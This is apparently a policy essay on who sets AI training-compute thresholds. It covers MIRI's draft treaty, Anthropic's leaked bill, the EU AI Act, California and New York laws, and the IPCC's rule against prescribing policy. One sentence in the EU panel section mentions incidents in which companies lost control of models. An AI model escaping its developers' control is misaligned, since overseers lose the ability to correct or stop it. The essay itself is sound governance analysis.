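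Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 5% is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 5%, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders answer that believing something to a certain degree is different from accepting a claim about that degree. They seem right about the logic, but in practice somebody on the panel still has to write down 1.5 for the standard deviation. Writing 2 instead would lower the cap for a 5% tolerance from 3.4 × 10^24 to 5.1 × 10^23, and panel members with strong feelings about the cap could work that out in advance.

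Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), offers a version of the reply that does not require exact probabilities. Scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a range or by saying only that something is possible. Nobody then needs to weigh the consequences of error, because there is practically no chance that the claim is false. The IPCC often does this, as when it gave a range of dates for reaching 1.5 °C instead of a single year. A compute panel that couldn't defend a bell curve could still report that nobody has ruled out danger at 10^26 FLOP. Betz argues for this partly on democratic grounds, because scientists who build values into their findings make a choice that should belong to citizens and their representatives.

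Both replies work for an assessing body but not for a body that has to set a cap, because a cap must be a single number. A law can't ban training runs above "somewhere between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP", since a developer planning a run of 10^26 needs to know whether it is legal. To get a number from the curve, the body has to pick a point on it, which means deciding how much risk to tolerate.

Picking the central estimate is still a choice. In the example, it would mean a cap of 10^27 FLOP with a 50% chance of being too high, which is more permissive than any cap in the table. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, because developers can train models of any size until there is a cap.

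The body could avoid making the value judgement if someone else set the tolerance. If a legislature wrote 5% into the law, experts could calculate 3.4 × 10^24 and publish it as a conditional statement. They could then give Jeffrey's reply again, but only because the legislature had made the value judgement.

Rudner's argument doesn't make the number arbitrary. On the invented curve, a company that wanted a cap of 10^28 FLOP would have to dispute the evidence or admit to accepting a 75% chance that the cap was too high. Evidence can therefore show how much risk a cap carries, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

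### MIRI's reasons for 10^24 FLOP

MIRI defends its proposed ban above 10^24 FLOP but says nobody knows how much compute is too much. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. It writes that a threshold set too low would waste a huge amount of value, while one set too high would be very dangerous.

Several of MIRI's reasons are empirical. AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research inside those companies, and OpenAI has said it plans to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also expects its agreement to take effect a year or two after it was written, and allows for efficiency gains in the meantime.

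Other reasons are practical. Inspectors could enforce a higher threshold more easily, because 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a run of 10^24. MIRI considered this but gave it little weight. It did set the lower threshold, where monitoring begins, high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The remaining reasons are about aims. Someone who worries mainly about job losses might want a cap so low that no new model beats the existing ones, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence. That aim probably allows a higher cap, but MIRI doesn't know how much higher, so it recommends staying below today's frontier.

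The agreement also reduces what people would lose under a low cap. They could keep using models trained before it took effect, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators could add exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. The world would still go without future general-purpose models, which might be a very large loss.

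Developers have already gone far past 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI itself believes that current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Efficiency gains only partly justify a limit that low. Even if efficiency improved 10x a year for two years, a run of 10^24 would only match a run of 10^26 today, a tenth of what the leading models used. MIRI has other reasons for a low limit, such as the chance that testers miss some of what a model can do and the need for its agreement to work even if illegal research into better algorithms continued. But much of the margin must come from plain caution, which MIRI doesn't quantify.

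This makes the proposal hard to dispute in detail. The same reasons would support 10^23 or 10^25 about equally well, so a negotiator who accepted all of them would still not know which to propose. The comparison with a driver braking in fog doesn't help, because a driver loses very little by braking, while people disagree about how much would be lost under a low cap. MIRI says it isn't tied to these thresholds and that treaty negotiators should give them much more thought. If MIRI stated even a rough risk tolerance, such as 1% or 5%, negotiators could see whether they disagreed with its estimate of the danger or with its attitude to risk.

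### The American dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In late 2026 a similar argument began in Washington over a compute threshold ten times higher. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, proposed it in a policy framework published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

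Anthropic then drafted a bill and sent it to a few congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill in a post on X that opened "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but warned that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes reports that Sacks commented again on 30 November, saying that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth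 of what the leading models use and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. This is compatible with Sacks's figure, since a few models may use far more compute than the rest. But it makes a higher threshold harder to defend, because raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude most of a leading developer's recent models, which a safety law surely ought to cover.

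Sacks compares the threshold with the frontier, which is the right comparison if the aim is to regulate only the few most advanced companies. The frontier is irrelevant if the aim is to catch dangerous models, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one.

The worry about startups is better founded. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^25 should cost around ten million, which plenty of startups could raise. The framework's financial test would protect them, since a company spending ten million dollars on a training run usually spends far less than a billion on research. If the bill keeps that test, Sacks's warning applies mainly to startups that have grown into large companies. But a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape the law,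 so the framework trades some safety for lower costs to small firms. Evidence can inform that trade but can't determine whether it is a good one.

Safety advocates also attacked the draft, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Part of the dispute was over another set of numbers, the bill's harm thresholds. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken this standard from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz calls such standards a compromise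 between worried people, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher.

These figures specify how bad an outcome has to be but not how probable. A 1% chance of 50 deaths might or might not count as a foreseeable risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that a federal court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators, so in practice a judge would choose the risk tolerance for each model.

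MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the compute at which Anthropic would start requiring tests. A testing threshold set too low does less harm than a ban set too low, so anyone using both would normally put the testing threshold below the ban, as MIRI does with its own two thresholds. The two organisations must therefore disagree about how much compute is dangerous, how much risk is acceptable or how much harm a ban would do. Neither has published the probabilities needed to tell which.

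The framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and the agency would have good reasons to raise or lower the threshold. To hold the permitted capability steady while efficiency improved 3x a year, it would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 after the first year. To cover only the leading developers while their training runs grew 5x a year, it would have to raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25. Even with perfect measurements of both growth rates, the agency could not choose between these changes without being told the threshold's purpose.

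## Who sets compute thresholds and who only assesses

Few official bodies are responsible for choosing a compute threshold. The two main international reviews of AI make no recommendations, and legislatures set the thresholds now in force. The rules for changing a threshold vary widely. In the European Union an executive body can change it, while a Californian state department can only recommend a change. Under MIRI's draft agreement, one official could change the threshold immediately, but only for a month.

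### The international assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments asked for it at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations comments on the drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations. The experts who write it have the final say over its content, and governments don't approve the text line by line.

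A regulator could use the paper's estimates of how fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency are growing to revise a threshold. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

The United Nations has created a second assessing body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and adopted the IPCC's slogan for it almost word for word. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Like the IPCC, the panel assesses existing research, and it can also produce shorter briefs on particular themes. It covers only non-military AI, which would complicate any work on compute because armies and companies can train models on the same chips.

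The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution has no voting rule for the panel's findings and no stage at which governments approve the text. Governments therefore have a say in who sits on the panel but do not control its report. In the IPCC, they have less say over the choice of authors but much more over the text.

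The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and its companion forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN against trying to regulate or stifle AI. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

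The American objection seems odd, because the panel cannot regulate anything or, under its mandate, even recommend a policy. The British delegate, more practically, urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The resolution had left those rules to the members.

The panel published its first findings in July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and repeats the IPCC's rule in the same words. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. One member's objection therefore need not hold up a sentence, whereas one delegation's objection can at the IPCC.

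The executive summary doesn't discuss compute thresholds. It treats computing power mainly as something few countries have, with the United States accounting for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. The report mentions that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but those thresholds limit risk rather than compute, and each company can set them at any level.

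Some of the report's claims are conditional, such as that expanding human capabilities safely through AI tutoring and mental health tools requires dedicated investment and policies. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before making major decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. MIRI uses much the same worry to justify a low threshold. The panel can describe the problem but can't recommend any solution, including MIRI's. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, is not bound by such a rule and urged leaders to act "without delay" when the report came out, according to the United Nations (2026).

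The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. It could estimate how likely training runs of various sizes are to produce a dangerous model, since an estimate would be a finding. But no other part of the UN arrangement could turn that estimate into a threshold. The companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year, and its main product is a summary by its co-chairs.

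### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

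A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also include a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class on other grounds, such as its number of users. The threshold therefore mostly determines which developers have to come forward and make a case, so an error in it is less serious than an error in a threshold for a ban.

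It also depends on developers to report their own compute honestly. Three policy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU in a November 2026 open letter to build the capacity to check these reports (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission first consults experts from the member states and can then decide by a majority of its members. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Blocking the change takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government has a veto. The Commission must state its reasons, as with other EU legal acts.

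The Act is less clear about whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements as one reason for an update, and they are a reason to lower it. But the presumption is meant to identify "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That definition supports raising the threshold as the most advanced models use more compute.

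Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Bengio also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption, presumably broader than the existing exception. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

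The Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months and described it as a product of 2023 technology. The rules were due to become enforceable that August. The Commission could have started the process at any time, so neither a veto nor a need for new legislation explains the delay. A quick procedure is of little use if the body in charge doesn't want to choose a new threshold or cannot decide what the threshold is for.

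### The EU's scientific panel

In June 2026 the EU also gained a panel of independent experts. Under the Act, the panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, on how to evaluate models and which ones to treat as systemic risks. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, with reasons. The Commission may then investigate the model or classify it as a systemic risk, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

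The panel cannot change the threshold, and the Commission doesn't have to act on its alerts. But the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy does not apply to the panel. It can recommend treating a model as a systemic risk, and the Act describes its tasks broadly enough to let it recommend a different threshold too.

So far the panel has worked on matters other than the threshold. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. On 23 November 2026 they discussed the scope of their first work, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission also invited them to suggest topics, so the panel could propose a review of the threshold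 without waiting for a request, and its work on evaluations would help with that review.

### Thresholds in American law

President Joe Biden set the first American compute threshold in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. An official can quickly adjust a threshold set this way, but the next president can abolish it just as quickly. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term.

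California's legislature tried to give a specialist board control over changes to its compute threshold. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figure every year by regulation, and each update would have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models before taking effect. The board would have included experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and people from the AI industry and the open-source community. The updates were meant to cover models that posed a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harms.

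Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected partly that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair criticism of a fixed threshold, but a weaker one of a threshold that a board could lower every year, although even a lower threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with very little compute.

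Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the 10^26 figure but has no board. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update them. The legislature can ignore these recommendations.

SB 53 requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. These are sensible criteria for a workable rule, and they favour compute over capabilities. But none of them specifies how much risk is acceptable, so the department could satisfy them all with a threshold of 10^25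 or 10^27 operations.

The first report will have to cover the 2026 Claude models, most of which took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to McCandlish. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so some of those models may exceed its 10^26 threshold. The others are not "frontier models" under the law, though they could still be above the EU's threshold.

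New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under changes that Hochul and the legislature agreed on, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports.

When a legislature sets the threshold, elected people make the value judgement, as Betz would want, but changes take longer. If the Californian department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027, the legislature must still pass a bill and the governor must sign it, and Californian laws normally take effect the following January. By then, if efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have at the time of the recommendation.

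### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out the full text of an agreement with two governing organs. Its rules for changing a threshold are the most detailed but the least tested, since no government has adopted them.

The Executive Council would hold the political power. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. It would set policy and the budget, and its decisions would need consensus. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the agreement more easily, and because they expect the two countries to dominate any deal on AI.

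The Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work, including tracking chips, monitoring training runs and testing models. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, but the council could dismiss them early. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft is inconsistent about how an ordinary threshold change would work. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but under Article XIV it "may change" them, subject to the council's veto. In MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, the technical body updates the thresholds itself, which fits Article XIV better.

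If the technical body can only propose a new threshold, both Washington and Beijing must agree to it, and the old number stays in place if either says nothing. If the body can set the threshold subject to a veto, the new number takes effect unless one of the governments openly objects. Negotiators would have to choose between these rules before signing, and they would probably care more about that choice than about the starting number.

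If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the council's approval, and any member can refuse.

Suppose inspectors tested a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal under the draft, and found that it could do much of the work of an AI researcher. The Director-General could lower the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. If either the United States or China then refused to approve the change, the ban would return to 10^24 after thirty days, whatever the inspectors had found. Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again. It is also unclear whether a council member could veto the order during the thirty days, although the commentary on the article suggests so, since it says any member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions.

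Even so, the Director-General would have more personal power over a compute threshold than anyone has under the American or European laws. A month is long enough to stop a training run that is about to start. The rule also puts pressure on the council to decide quickly, and it favors the looser limit, which returns if the council does nothing. A rule that kept the stricter limit until the council voted to remove it would be safer if the Director-General was right, but it would also let one unelected official hold up research for as long as either government wished.

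A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could block a run in that range without changing the thresholds. The technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities, or grant exemptions from the ban.

The draft does little to ensure that threshold changes are explained. The council must send every member country the reasons for any amendment it proposes and the expected effects. But the technical body can change a threshold without an amendment, and the draft doesn't require it to send an explanation when it does. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds needed revising, but these tests would usually stay confidential. It might give governments a summary of the results, and the Director-General could release the details if this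 might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

There are good reasons for secrecy, since a test report might reveal how to get dangerous help from a model. But a country outside the council could see its companies' training runs become illegal without learning why. Such countries could recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject, and could attend a review conference every three years. They would have much less influence than they have in the IPCC.

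Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps are common in arms control because they prevent arguments about what vaguer words mean. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This precedent supports putting a number in the treaty, but not the arrangements for changing it. A kiloton is as destructive now as it was in 1974, so no technical body had to keep revising the cap.

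### Canada's proposed board

Canada is promoting another international body, the Technology Stability Board. By September 2026, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with other governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In December he said something needed to be set up very quickly. Prime Minister Mark Carney has also been pushing the idea (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The November open letter to EU leaders asked them to support it.

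Canada does not appear to have published a mandate that contains a compute threshold or the power to set one. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, an international body that Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. It cannot bind its members, but it recommends numbers, such as how much loss-absorbing capacity the largest banks should have. A technology board on the same model could recommend a compute threshold and leave governments to put it into law. Canada could also end up with a body that only shares information about incidents, and supporters who want more should ask for it before governments agree on the mandate.

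### The bodies compared

The outputs in the table are the four kinds defined earlier.

| Body | Output | Who decides | Voting rule | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Findings | The chair and writers; they set no threshold | No government vote on the text | No threshold to justify |
| UN scientific panel | Findings and conditional statements | Its 40 members; they set no threshold | None in the resolution; "broad consensus" for the first report | No threshold to justify |
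| EU scientific panel | Findings and recommendations | The panel advises; the Commission decides | No vote on the threshold | Yes, for alerts about models |
| European Commission | Binding decision | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Majority of commissioners; a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council can block | Yes |
| California Department of Technology (SB 53) | Recommendation | The legislature and governor | Ordinary legislation | Yearly report to the legislature |
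| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047, vetoed) | Binding decision | A state agency, with the board's approval | Approval by a nine-member board | The bill listed factors to consider |
| New York legislature (RAISE Act) | Binding decision | The legislature and governor | Ordinary legislation | None |
| Coalition Technical Body (MIRI's draft) | Recommendation or binding decision, depending on the article | The technical body, subject to the Executive Council | Any council member can veto | None stated for thresholds |
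| Director-General (MIRI's draft) | Binding decision for thirty days | The Director-General alone | None at first; council approval after thirty days | None stated |
| Executive Council (MIRI's draft) | Binding decision | The United States and China at first | Consensus | Only for amendments |
| Technology Stability Board (proposed) | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

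## Whether the IPCC's legitimacy depends on not prescribing

Most bodies that could change a compute threshold would have to recommend or decide a number. The IPCC does neither, and its authors often credit this restraint with making its reports acceptable to governments. If every expert body needs the same restraint, a threshold-setting body would lose acceptance by recommending or deciding a number.

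The test of legitimacy is whether people accept a result as rightful even when they dislike it, because anyone can accept a report that supports what they already wanted to do. Legitimacy also differs from accuracy. A government can reject a correct report because foreigners wrote it, or accept a mistaken one because its own experts checked it.

Political scientists usually distinguish three sources of legitimacy:

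- Input legitimacy comes from who takes part. A country is more likely to accept a report if its scientists helped to write it and its delegates approved it.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from how the body does its work, such as whether authors consider all the evidence and answer their critics.
- Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the people affected. A fair and careful report has little of it if it arrives after the decision.

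Not prescribing policy can affect each of these. It probably helps Saudi Arabia and a low-lying Pacific island state work on the same report, which strengthens input legitimacy. But it may reduce output legitimacy among readers who wanted advice.

### The argument in four steps

The case for the IPCC's restraint goes roughly like this:

1. Governments endorse IPCC reports because the choice of policy stays with them.
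2. That endorsement is a main source of the reports' authority.
3. Governments would stop endorsing the reports if the reports prescribed policy.
4. So the IPCC's legitimacy depends on not prescribing.

Step 2 has good support. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in early 2024 that approving every word by consensus gives the reports a particular authority in climate negotiations, according to Columbia Energy Exchange's *A New Cycle of Climate Science Assessments*. A delegation that has approved a sentence in the IPCC can't easily dispute it at the next climate summit. In World Economic Forum's *Top climate change scientist explains how to 'get the work done'* (2023), Skea said that what governments agree in the IPCC "will lock them in".

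The lock-in complicates step 1. Governments approve a report knowing that it will limit what they can say later, so they must want more than to preserve their freedom to choose. They also get a say over the wording and a common set of facts to negotiate from. Still, they would give up much more of that freedom if the report also named the policy.

Step 3 is the hardest to test, because the IPCC has avoided prescribing policy for more than three decades. The consensus rule makes the step plausible, since almost any serious climate policy would cost some member a lot of money, and one determined member can hold up the text. But a body that decided by majority vote would have less of this problem.

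Governments do sometimes agree on prescriptions by consensus. At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, they called for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of renewable energy capacity. They reached that agreement by bargaining, and everyone understood it as a political deal. Governments might therefore still endorse a prescriptive IPCC report, but only after similar bargaining, and few people would then treat it as a summary of the science. This version of step 3 is more convincing than the original and leads to the same conclusion.

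Skea's experience is consistent with this. In the working group on physical science, governments cannot really argue with the scientists, who know far more than they do. But officials know a great deal about cutting emissions, so approving the reports of the working group on that subject is a different and more difficult process. If governments already bargain harder as the subject gets closer to policy, they would presumably bargain hardest over a recommendation.

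### What happened in 1990

The IPCC's first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, comes closest to a test of this question. An American chaired one of its three working groups, which covered "response strategies", including legal questions. Skodvin cites research finding that the United States used this position to promote its domestic efforts and to argue that further action was not urgent. Governments had no separate forum for climate negotiations yet, so they began negotiating inside the scientific panel.

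Some developing countries disliked this. They feared, according to Pearce and Mahony in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, that the West would use its dominance of climate science to dictate the terms of climate policy. India and others wanted the panel to lose its negotiating role. In December 1990, the UN General Assembly set up a separate Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which drafted the UNFCCC. The IPCC went back to assessing science and promised to be neutral on policy.

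This supports the four-step argument, since governments objected when the panel came close to making policy, and they moved that work elsewhere. But the developing countries complained about whose experts would shape the policy, and they might have objected much less to a panel in which they had equal weight. The episode therefore supports the claim that legitimacy depends on participation at least as well as the claim that it depends on not prescribing, and one case isn't enough to separate the two.

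Mixing science and negotiation did not ruin the first assessment. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, write that the 1990 report urged global action and played a decisive role in creating the UNFCCC. Skodvin suggests that the response group may even have protected the scientists by giving governments a place to argue about policy while the panel was new and vulnerable to political pressure.

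Distrust continued after the negotiations were moved out of the IPCC. The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. India's government had challenged the claim during the review, and it turned out to be wrong. India commissioned its own glaciologists and set up a national network to assess climate change, which some people called the "Indian IPCC". Brazilian scientists thought that models from richer countries misrepresented tropical forests, and Brazil also created its own panel.

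A chapter in De Pryck and Hulme on the two countries suggests that their low participation in IPCC reports may partly explain their lower trust in the conclusions. Both disputes were about findings. The IPCC had not told India what to do about its glaciers, but this did not help once Indian officials concluded that the panel had ignored them.

### Disputes over reports that prescribe nothing

The current deadlock over the timetable for the seventh assessment also has little to do with prescription. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal advocates of publishing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions after the 2028 stocktake. Skea said in an interview carried by Space Daily that supporters of a slower timetable want to give governments more time to review the drafts and researchers in developing countries more time to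 publish work that the reports can assess.

Countries on the other side want the reports finished in time to be useful for the stocktake. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records the same division. In effect, these countries appeal to output legitimacy, while their opponents appeal to input legitimacy. Some countries that sell oil and gas may also prefer the stocktake to go ahead without the new reports. If so, they must think a report can affect policy without prescribing any.

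The United States, which had pushed for an intergovernmental panel in the 1980s, has gone much further. Its delegation missed the IPCC's February 2025 meeting in China, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. About 50 Americans were still working on IPCC reports as authors and reviewers in 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*.

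In November 2026, Trump claimed in a post that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" its climate projections. Crosscheck's *Did the UN IPCC Withdraw or Debunk Climate Science?* (2026) examined five claims in the post and rated four false and one misleading. Independent researchers had updated a set of scenarios, but the IPCC had not abandoned its science. Trump was disputing the IPCC's findings here. The United States also voted against the members of the UN's AI panel, whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

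None of this refutes the four steps, which make restraint necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. But it does show that restraint alone can achieve little, since a government that rejects the findings won't be won over just because the report makes no recommendations.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sees a different threat in poor quality control. His *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), published in The Honest Broker, examines how the latest assessment treated American hurricane losses adjusted for growth in wealth. The impacts report cited one study that found no increase, but Pielke counts nine such studies. The volume of research makes such selection hard to avoid. The first assessment cited more than 60% of the published literature on climate change, and the fifth cited about 20%.

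Pielke has a personal stake because he wrote some of the uncited studies, and he says that a senior IPCC official ruled out ever inviting him to be an author. But other people can check the citations. If Pielke is right, the panel is losing throughput legitimacy, and it could lose much more even if it never issues a recommendation.

### Influence without prescription

Many scholars of science and politics doubt that the IPCC avoids prescription. They think authors and governments renegotiate the line between relevant and prescriptive for each report. Countries also differ in how they expect experts to behave. The science scholar Sheila Jasanoff has found that Americans tend to expect interested parties to argue over evidence in public, while German policymaking depends on experts reaching an inclusive consensus. The same sentence may therefore sound like advocacy to American officials and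 ordinary expert advice to German ones, as the dispute over the "burning embers" diagram suggests.

Others think the panel already prescribes. New Economic Thinking's *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking*, a paper co-written by the economist Terry Barker, argues that the scenario process is prescriptive even though the IPCC tries to prevent this. It says the scenarios used by the working group on cutting emissions promote carbon pricing as a single solution for every country.

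If the critics are right, governments have been endorsing prescriptive reports for years, and step 3 looks false. A defender could answer that governments object only to explicit prescriptions. That is probably true, but then much of the IPCC's legitimacy depends on wording, and the panel can steer policy substantially as long as it avoids the word "should".

Skea says that authors often draft sentences that sound like recommendations, then reword them to say that if a government does X, Y will follow. He compares the finished report to an à la carte menu with no chef's suggestion. The rewording is more than cosmetic because it restores the condition that a recommendation leaves out, so a government that doesn't want Y can see that it has no reason to do X.

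Even with every recommendation removed, a report can mislead if it leaves out many of the available options. Critics say this about the IPCC pathways that rely on carbon capture.

### Authors who want to prescribe

During the Dubai summit in December 2023, five IPCC lead authors told *The Guardian* that scientists should be able to prescribe policies and oversee how governments carry them out, according to Salon's *Climate scientists need power to prescribe climate policies* (2023). One of them, Sonia Seneviratne, said it was getting harder to be relevant without being prescriptive. Another, Gert-Jan Nabuurs, complained that authors "can't make hard statements on what should be done".

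Seneviratne and Nabuurs seem to have wanted different things. Seneviratne's example was a statement that certain policies are needed "if you want to achieve this aim set by policymakers". The IPCC's rule already allows conditional statements like this. Nabuurs appears to have wanted real recommendations, but also said that countries were gaining influence over the panel as its independence declined. Recommendations would give those countries more reason to interfere, which could easily make that problem worse.

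Skea rejected the proposal. He said scientists can recommend whatever they like as individuals, but the IPCC belongs to governments and its chair has to keep to what they approved. Skea does not object to prescription in general. He was a founding member of the United Kingdom's Committee on Climate Change and chaired Scotland's Just Transition Commission, and has said that the job in such roles was to produce policy recommendations. He called that work a very different kind of activity, in which members filter the science and may be more selective about what they look at.

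Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist also want the panel to give policy advice. They argue in De Pryck and Hulme's book that the Paris Agreement left each country to plan its own emissions cuts, so governments now need to know which policies would work for them. By advice they mean findings on how feasible the options are, which they say the IPCC can provide without telling governments which to choose.

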